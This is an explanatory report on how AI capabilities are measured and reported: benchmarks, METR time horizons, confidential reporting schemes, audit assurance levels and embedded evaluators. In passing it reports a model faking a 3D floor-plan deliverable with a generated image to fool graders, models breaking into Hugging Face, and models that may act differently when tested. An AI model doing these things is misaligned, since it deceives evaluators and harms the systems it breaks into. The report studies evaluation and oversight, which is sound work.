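GDPval covers 44 of the more than 800 occupations in the US government's classification of jobs. METR's time horizon covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and other work that judges can assess by looking or listening. APEX-Agents, the test by Vidgen and colleagues, covers three well-paid office professions. Hardly any of this applies to nursing, driving, cooking or teaching a class.

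New testers fill some gaps. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an index of how well AI systems control robots. By November 2026, the best system could reliably do 43% of the tasks on five robot benchmarks (at least four times in five), up from 25% three months earlier. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, covering tasks across occupations. It drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list and gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. Of the sources here, it comes closest to a broad task-level report, but it is a research study that no one is required to repeat next quarter.

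Even within the occupations they cover, the tests omit much of what makes work difficult. On the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of results, so it never has to deal with people who change their minds halfway through or forget to mention something important. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but they think even top scores would mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, not that whole professions disappear.

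METR's November update included some less tidy work, asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

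The companies have better evidence about messy work because they can watch their own staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and Epoch's index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these horizons itself, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, the public has this correction only because OpenAI and Google chose to publish their data.

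### What people learn by using AI

Personal experience with AI is less reliable than it feels. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The programmers' misjudgment matters more, because they were experts judging work they had just done.

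People can also underestimate how quickly AI is improving. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave only a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March that forecast already felt "much too conservative", and by November the leading models had time horizons of about a working week. A specialist's forecast is only indirect evidence of what the public believes, but someone who tried a chatbot in January and gave up would have been even less likely to follow the progress.

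Published measures don't necessarily correct such mistakes. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company bosses have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR's chart has encouraged that kind of thinking, although it doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do. Opinion polls reveal little about how common these mistakes are, since they mostly measure whether people like or fear AI rather than whether they know what it can do.

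Many people also try a weaker system than the one they read about in the news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said the new model would go to subscribers on four paid ChatGPT plans and to developers, and didn't mention free users. A teacher who tests an essay question on a free account may therefore conclude that AI can't answer it, while a pupil with a subscription gets a good essay. It's unclear how large that difference is on ordinary tasks, because the main measures mostly compare models at settings the tester chooses, rather than the free and paid versions of one product.

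As with the invoice-checkers, those settings can matter as much as the model. EconoTimes reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. A subscriber can't easily tell which score better reflects the product they use.

### Speed, cost and training for the test

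The fastest results tend to come from tests that software can grade. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and that it can't promise to cover every important model. As of October 6, 2026, the last update listed on its page was from May 8, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all came out between those dates.

Human grading is slower than AI grading, but so far there is no good substitute. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge credited GPT-5.5 with automating 17.9% of projects, while human graders had found 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's floor-plan projects shows why. The model used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could catch the fake only by opening the 3D file and seeing the crude shapes inside. However, the AI judge ranked the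 models in nearly the right order, so it could help track their relative progress between human gradings.

The computing bills are substantial but not enormous. The Remote Labor Index allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, or at most $36,000 for all 240, not counting the judges' pay. The two ARC-AGI-3 runs cost $26,098 and $18,817. The tests also need upkeep. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a date that has now passed, so a model may be able to look up events it was supposed to predict. Epoch has begun to review other people's benchmarks. In October it announced that it had verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four more.

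An official report would have all these costs and delays. It would be slower than Artificial Analysis, but it need not be slower than METR or the Remote Labor Index, which are closer to what it would have to do. The objection that developers would train for the test is stronger. A single government test would be more useful to a developer's marketing department than any one of the dozens of existing tests, and a buyer can always invent a private test that no developer has seen. A publisher could reduce the problem by keeping its tasks secret, as the Remote Labor Index does with 230 of its 240 projects, and by replacing them regularly. It would also help if the official report added to the existing tests without displacing them, since it is harder for a developer to train for many different tests.

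## The case for reporting to governments and auditors instead of the public

Keeping test tasks secret makes it harder for developers to train for them. Some researchers and companies would also keep many of the results confidential and send them to governments, auditors or both. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

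### How publication could do harm

Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because the details that let readers interpret a result also let attackers copy it. As with the invoice tests, a useful report on breaking into computer networks would have to describe the set-up. If testers spent months building a harness that doubled a model's success rate, an attacker with access to the same model could copy the harness from the report instead of having to develop one.

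In biology, even the scores could help an attacker. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists separate abilities that developers might test, such as identifying the most hazardous and accessible biological agents and explaining how to acquire or make one. An attacker could use the score for each ability to decide which parts of the work to give to a model.

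Publication can also help competitors. If a company's training methods leak, rivals can copy them. Even if the company publishes only a score, a rival that learns it is far behind may spend more on its own model or cut its safety testing short.

A further argument is that companies will be more candid in private. Kolt and colleagues note that reporting incidents can damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Publication makes these problems worse because customers, journalists and opposing lawyers can read the results.

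A regulator may be able to act on an unpublished result. If a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, a cybersecurity agency can warn the hospitals and press the developer for better safeguards, while a member of the public can do very little. Kolt and colleagues compare this with aviation, where regulators inspect new aircraft technology that passengers never see. But an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, and confidential reporting to someone without such power is a much weaker substitute for publication.

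### Who would report what to whom

Kolt and colleagues worked out a scheme in some detail. (Kolt and two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would do the reporting.) They sorted the information into three categories with different recipients:

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, data and computing; what people use the model for | Governments |
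| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, customer screening | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

The independent experts would come from universities and civil society, and would also advise governments on what to ask for. The general public would not receive reports in any category. A government body would need to be impartial and able to keep the information secure, understand it and respond to it. Few agencies had all these qualities in 2024, and Kolt and colleagues called the combination a new "muscle" for governments to develop. They suggested that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field.

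Several rules would protect developers. Only developers that contributed information would receive any, so a company could not learn from its rivals while revealing nothing. Incident reports to other developers would describe what the model did, but leave out its architecture, training methods, data and computing. The organisers could also remove the company's name from reports to rivals and experts, though readers might guess it from the tests. Reports to governments would include the name. To show good faith, developers could pay a deposit on joining and recover it gradually as they kept reporting.

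Companies could start this reporting voluntarily. A law could then protect them from liability for what they disclose, fund the agencies that receive the reports, and penalize negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The categories are hard to keep apart because a technique for making a model behave as intended may also make it more capable, so it's unclear whether rivals should hear about it. The scheme also does little to keep disclosures from spurring rivals on. Participating developers would see evidence of dangerous abilities in one another's models and, for biology, details of the harnesses and extra training used in the tests. Because there are only a handful of leading companies, removing a company's name would not hide for long that one of them had pulled ahead.

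### What an auditor could vouch for

Kolt and colleagues' scheme depends heavily on what developers choose to report, although they suggest approved auditors could help catch misreporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors the main role. Independent organisations would get secure access to confidential information and use it to check developers' claims about safety and security. Company boards and executives would see the full reports, as would regulators in some cases. Everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version.

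Because audits differ in how much they can prove, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.
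- At AAL-3, they take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes.
- At AAL-4, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

The levels describe confidence in the audit, so a company could get a highly critical report at AAL-2. Suppose a company claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the version the company supplied. With the wider access of AAL-2, the auditor might also check whether the company's staff use a version that doesn't refuse.

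Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all systems within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so even a good auditor can't rule out serious deception by the company, and readers of the public summary have to allow for that possibility.

They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. The same rule would improve task-level reports, since a product's performance on invoices can change whenever the company updates the software.

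### What companies have agreed to

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should also keep models from breaking into computer systems.
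2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

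In the four steps as Mascellino describes them, the auditor reports its findings to the board of the company it is checking, and nothing requires it to report to the government or the public. This arrangement relies on companies to act on internal warnings, but Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

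Anthropic has gone further than the accord. In October 2026 it announced that a METR team had much the same access as its own employees. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR can tell readers that material was redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

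These terms are a clear improvement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, although it did neither. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's summary for the system card, but METR had to approve the final text.

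Anthropic still has a say in how much of what METR learns reaches the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how that company also invites outside experts to test its leading models, partly to guard against blind spots and partly to make the models' abilities and risks more transparent.

### Whether the public can trust the insiders

The best evidence for inside access comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that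 one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A reader of the public version could have doubted the wording, but would not have had the figures to challenge it.

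The main objection is that a company can capture or silence an assessor who works inside it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

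Money is a smaller concern. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its October assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the work. METR acknowledges that other AI companies have also given it access and free use of their models. Free use helps an organisation that studies AI, but losing access altogether would hurt it far more.

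METR's record is better than Gyges's argument would predict. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. By October Anthropic had given METR more access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. It is still unknown whether METR could keep its desks at Anthropic after publishing something that seriously threatened the company's business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but the comparison fails here because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

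The staffing problem is harder to dismiss. METR's October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. It addressed essentially one question at one company. At that rate, a team of six could not also check how well Anthropic's products do hundreds of kinds of ordinary work.

A government does not depend on a company's goodwill in the same way, but it can be just as secretive. In August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release but declined to publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The thresholds and the models it covers are also secret, and smaller AI companies objected, according to Fortune (2026). So when the government says nothing about a model, the public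 can't tell whether the model passed a review, failed one or never had one.

### Work with nothing to hide

The dangers of publication are small for bookkeeping and translation. If a report shows that an accounting product approves one bad invoice in ten, attackers learn little that they could not learn by buying the product. Such a report would also reveal no trade secrets, since the tester uses a product that anyone can buy. The people who most need the results, accounts departments and translators' clients, would never see a confidential briefing to a ministry.

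Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, only governments would receive information about the tasks people use a model for, while governments, rival developers and independent experts would all receive evidence that it could help with a cyberattack. The tighter limit on usage information is odd, but the reason is commercial, since usage statistics reveal a company's business. That may justify protecting the company's own records, but it gives no reason to keep an outsider's test of a released product confidential.

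Auditors might not produce the missing information either. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors mainly check companies' safety and security, but also look at harm from unreliable systems, which could include some everyday errors. OpenAI likewise describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. An auditor could do all of this well without measuring how often a product makes everyday errors, such as misreading a delivery note.

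Some ordinary tasks carry risks. A model that finds software faults for engineers to repair may also find them for attackers, and a model that translates well can help a fraudster write to victims in another language. Publishing a translation score adds almost nothing to the danger, because fraudsters can try the product themselves. The risk of publishing results on software faults depends on how much the tester reveals.

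### Publishing the level but withholding the method

A compromise for dangerous tasks is to publish how well the system did but not how the tester got it to do so. The published ExploitGym results work roughly like this. Readers can learn how many of the vulnerabilities each model exploited without getting the code for any of the attacks.

Publishing a model's level of ability without the method solves much of the problem of attackers. They learn which model is most worth stealing, or whose safeguards are most worth defeating, but they still have to do the difficult work themselves. Defenders can use the level alone, since a hospital that learns how good models have become at exploiting known software flaws has a reason to install its updates sooner. Biology needs more caution, because a separate level for each step could guide an attacker even without the method. A tester could publish one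 broad rating for biology and give the details to a government.

Trade secrets are easy to protect for released products, but an unreleased model's level of performance may itself be a secret, and the company may not want anyone to know that the model exists. The company may also object to publishing the evidence behind a conclusion. Anthropic did so with METR's October assessment, although METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk.

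A good deal was still made public. Bot Mutiny reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also published an analysis of Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, which found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

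So readers got the level, a wide range of uncertainty, some of the reasoning, and a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that kind of evidence would be the most useful for other researchers to see and argue about.

The compromise does least to avoid spurring rivals. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Withholding a training method stops rivals from copying it. But rivals would hurry if they learned that Anthropic may be improving its models twice as fast as before, and METR published that information, which only withholding the level would have kept from them.

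How much pressure a public report adds depends on what rivals already know. They can test a released product within hours, and its developer has usually advertised its best scores, so a report would add very little. A report on an unreleased model could add a lot, although it might also calm a rival that had imagined something stronger. Limiting the reports to released products would avoid most of the problem but leave out the models that outsiders know least about.

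If the tester withholds the set-up, readers also can't tell whether a low score on a hacking test reflects a weak model or a poor harness. An auditor could examine the set-up in private and publish a judgement on how hard the tester had tried, with an assurance level attached, but readers would still have to take the auditor's word for it. They wouldn't have to for a test on invoices, because the tester could publish the whole set-up and anyone who doubted the score could rerun the test.

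## The case that test scores cannot show what a system can do

Rerunning a test can confirm a score but can't show that the score means what readers think it means. Critics of testing make several arguments on this point, most of which count more against an overall score than against a report on one task.

### A doubled score is not a doubled ability

If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that the usual measures of AI progress can likewise rank systems but can't show how far apart they are.

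Claims about the size of a gap need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30. Saying that one thing is twice as hot as another also requires a true zero, which the kelvin scale has. Benchmark scores have equal units and a true zero as counts of right answers, but people care about the ability behind the answers, and a small rise in the score could reflect a large rise in ability, or the reverse. The value of a rise also varies by task. An autopilot that is right 95% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last few points, while a system that looked for scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it succeeded only 1% of the time.

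More elaborate measures have the same problem. Epoch AI's index uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores into units of ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes depend on the choice of curve. Epoch found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits its data about equally well, and on a straight line the second rise would be only about 1.7 times the first. According to the essay, though, this choice makes little difference to the broad trend.

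A bigger problem, according to the essay, is which tests go into the index. Testers write new benchmarks to separate the newest models, and since 2024 they have concentrated on mathematics, programming and reasoning, where those models are strongest. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, but changes in the tests could explain some of that. The essay describes this evidence as far from conclusive, because the same pattern could appear if the models really had improved faster.

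METR's time horizon has a real unit, minutes of human work, but minutes are not units of ability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two consecutive versions would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined. The essay suggests it is more believable that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady improvement would look explosive when measured in minutes.

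*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and putting sample outputs side by side, instead of reducing everything to a number. A task-level report could include both.

### Success on one task may not carry over to the next

A general-purpose system can combine tasks in endless ways. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through Latin poetry. No tester can try every combination, and a system that does well on equations and Latin verse separately may still do poorly when it has to combine them.

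Performance on even a single task can be hard to sum up. Burden imagines a chess computer that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. Examiners can usually assume that a person who solves the hard problems could solve the easy ones. The models that matched invoices correctly until somebody corrected a delivery record show why this assumption is risky with AI.

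Burden argues that the purpose of testing is prediction. A university uses an entrance exam to predict how applicants will do on the course. But a test that predicts well for people may not do so for other minds. A dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, mainly because it can't read. AI systems can instead have an advantage, since they may have read thousands of past papers, and people who write exams for humans assume that no candidate has.

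There is little evidence on whether scores predict usefulness at work, and most of it concerns programmers. As the longest time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%. The second estimate has many caveats, but taken at face value, the two imply that productivity rose by about half while the horizon rose fivefold. The horizon therefore moved in the same direction as productivity but was a poor guide to the size of the change. Coding agents also changed the way many programmers work without any visible jump in the horizon, as the same essay points out.

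GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave such different results for other paid work that they can't both be good measures of how much of it AI could do.

### Tests wear out, and many had faults to begin with

Once systems reach the top scores on a test, it can no longer show what they can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous levels of ability in earlier models, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's job. They said no, but the opinions of 16 employees are weak evidence for an outsider.

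Testers can write harder tests, but these get more expensive as the tasks get longer. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. By the time they had finished, a new model might be able to do most of the tasks.

Contamination, which badly inflated the Baidu model's scores, is hard to prevent. Test writers can encrypt their questions. They can also add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the questions and leave them out of the training data, but they can't make developers look for it.

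*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known review of benchmark quality. The researchers interviewed more than 20 people who make, use or rely on benchmarks, and drew up 46 good practices, such as defining the ability a benchmark tests, involving experts in the field, reporting how well people do on it, and publishing working code. They then gave 24 benchmarks up to 15 points for each practice.

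The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation, which covers whether other people can run the test. Seventeen of the 24 provided no easy way to reproduce their original results, and another four provided only part of what was needed. Fourteen neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, so a reader could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or noise.

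MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, received the lowest quality score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, received 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had all reported results on both tests without mentioning the difference in quality.

These marks are a rough guide because every practice counts equally, so giving a contact address adds as much to a benchmark's mark as involving experts. The review also did not assess whether each benchmark measures what it claims to. GPQA did well in the review, but Reuel later rejected an 87% score on it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel says that many benchmark creators now use the review's checklist, so quality may have improved since 2024.

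### Nobody can mark work beyond expert level

Even a new, carefully made test needs somebody who can recognise a good answer. Manheim uses chess as an example in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, researchers could have ranked chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves, and this would have worked well for decades. It would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the best programs were finding good moves that grandmasters would have marked as mistakes.

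Chess programs that outplay people can still be tested against each other, and people can check a mathematical proof that they could not have found. Medical systems are harder to test. If a system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, the test counts a false alarm, so the system's score falls because it is better than the doctors. Somebody could check a year later whether the patient developed cancer, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. If the system recommended a better treatment, doctors might reject it, and then there would be no outcome to check.

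Tests that use human judges have a related ceiling. On the Remote Labor Index, a system would score 100% whether it equalled the freelancers every time or far surpassed them.

The argument is less worrying for work whose results people can judge for themselves. A client can often tell that one design is better than another without being able to produce either. The argument is most convincing where even the best experts make many mistakes and the truth takes years to emerge.

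### ADeLe's reply: rate what each question demands

The most developed reply to the sceptics is ADeLe, a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They agree that average scores explain little and predict badly. Their remedy is to describe questions and AI systems on the same scales, in four steps:

1. **Rate the questions.** Written rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand: 11 general abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, how unusual the question is, and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale starts at 0 and has a top category of "5 or more".
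2. **Test the system.** It answers a large set of rated questions.
3. **Estimate its abilities.** For each scale, the researchers plot the system's success rate at each level, using only questions whose other demands are no higher. They fit an S-shaped curve, and the system's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time.
4. **Predict new results.** A statistical program learns how the ratings, along with how hard the answer is to guess, relate to the system's successes and failures. It can then estimate the chance of success on a question that the system has never seen.

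In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five members of the team also rated a sample. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

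The researchers then tested 15 models and measured the predictions using AUROC. This is the probability that the program making the predictions gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gets 0.5, and so does predicting from a model's average score, because that gives every question the same chance. The table compares ADeLe with two programs that made predictions from the text of the question. One was a language model trained for the purpose, and the other used numerical summaries of the words.

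| Questions to predict | ADeLe | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe's advantage is greatest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. Its estimated chances of success were also close to the actual rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. The nearest figure in the research is an AUROC of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct.

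Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the results for each model in a preprint of the same title. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Like today's leading models, o1 works through a problem at length before it answers. The researchers think the predictions suffered partly because they had too few questions that were hard enough for o1 to fail. That is plausible, but they have not yet shown that harder questions would solve the problem.

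### How far ADeLe answers the sceptics

ADeLe is most effective against the argument that success on one task reveals nothing about performance on the next. It can also explain seemingly contradictory results. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning but 13.3% on another, and ADeLe's ratings show that the second test is much more demanding.

The ratings also support the complaint that benchmarks often measure the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues expected a good benchmark to cover a range of levels on the abilities it claims to test and to demand little of anything else. None of the 20 benchmarks did both. A test of medical calculation, for example, mostly measured whether a model could pick details out of a long text. The ADeLe Team, writing for a wider audience, lists 14 of the benchmarks, nine of which did not properly measure any of the abilities they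 claimed to test. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, though, and a test of only very hard questions would fail because its range is too narrow.

ADeLe makes progress on the problem of units but does not solve it. The meaning of a level doesn't depend on which other models have taken the test. By contrast, the ADeLe Team notes that three attempts to extract basic abilities from patterns in models' scores found three, two and one, partly because they used different models and tests. A model's ability on an ADeLe scale also depends less on the mix of questions than its average score does. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% on questions that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

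But the levels are defined by a rule of thumb. About one person in ten can answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question, and so on. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated this against real populations. Even if they did, the levels would measure how rare an ability is among people, and an ability that is ten times rarer is not obviously one level greater in any deeper sense.

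ADeLe deals with contamination only indirectly. GPT-4o rates how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, but nobody checks the tested model's training data. ADeLe also doesn't address Manheim's objection, because the researchers used only questions with clear right answers and left out tasks that call for long responses or have several good solutions.

The published version also covers only text, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. Its accuracy may not carry over to an agent that spends an hour checking invoices. The scales already have other uses, though. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small sets of test questions, which could make testing cheaper.

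### What is left of the objections when the report covers one task

An accounts department needs to know how many invoices in a hundred a system will get wrong, not how much ability it has. Errors can be counted, so going from four to two halves the number of mistakes, though not necessarily their cost. The scale problem means that test scores can't support a claim that one system is twice as capable as another, and it makes averages across unrelated tasks hard to interpret, but it hardly affects an error rate on one task.

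Saturation is also less of a problem. Unlike a test of general ability, which needs ever harder questions, a test on invoices never needs to be harder than the invoices that firms receive.

The variety of possible tasks is a harder problem, because even a well-specified task has many versions. A product that handles British builders' invoices may fail on a German hospital's. Testers can report which invoices they used and make no claims about other kinds, but readers will still be tempted to generalise.

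Contamination and poor design can ruin a narrow test as easily as a broad one. Both problems are easier to fix when the task is routine. Firms produce new invoices every day, for example, and two clerks can usually agree on the right answer. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, its scores on both narrow and broad tests may be misleading.

Manheim's objection applies fully to reports on expert work. A report on cancer diagnosis based on doctors' opinions could give the best system a low score. A report based on which patients later became ill would be more trustworthy, but by the time it could be written, the company would probably have replaced the system.

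## How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones

AI companies use their new models for weeks or months before selling them, and they may never sell some of them. Outsiders can't run these models, so they have to infer the size of the gap from proofs, leaks, company statements and a few published charts.

A company's best internal model may lead the company's own released models by much more than it leads the best model the public can buy from any company. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale, did about ten times as well as Anthropic's released Claude Opus 4.6, but only about a third better than OpenAI's released GPT-5.5.

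### What outsiders know at the end of 2026

Mathematical results are the easiest evidence to check. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems, according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The proofs establish a lower bound on what these models can do, but readers have to take the company's word for how much human help or computing time a model had.

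Results from an unreleased model measure its lead only if a released model tries the same problems under the same conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it solved or made progress on 372. If OpenAI ran its next public model on the same problems, comparing the two success rates would directly measure the gap in mathematics, but it would reveal little about the gap in other tasks, such as handling invoices.

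The best numerical estimate comes from company data that outsiders have seen. METR's October assessment of Anthropic includes a chart of the company's released and internal models, scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculated the gap between them for each day from late February to late September 2026. It averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable. For comparison, the two leading released models were two points apart on Epoch's own index in September. How many months 5 points represents depends on how fast scores are rising. At 15 points a year it would be four months, and at 30 points a year, two. (Both rates are illustrative.)

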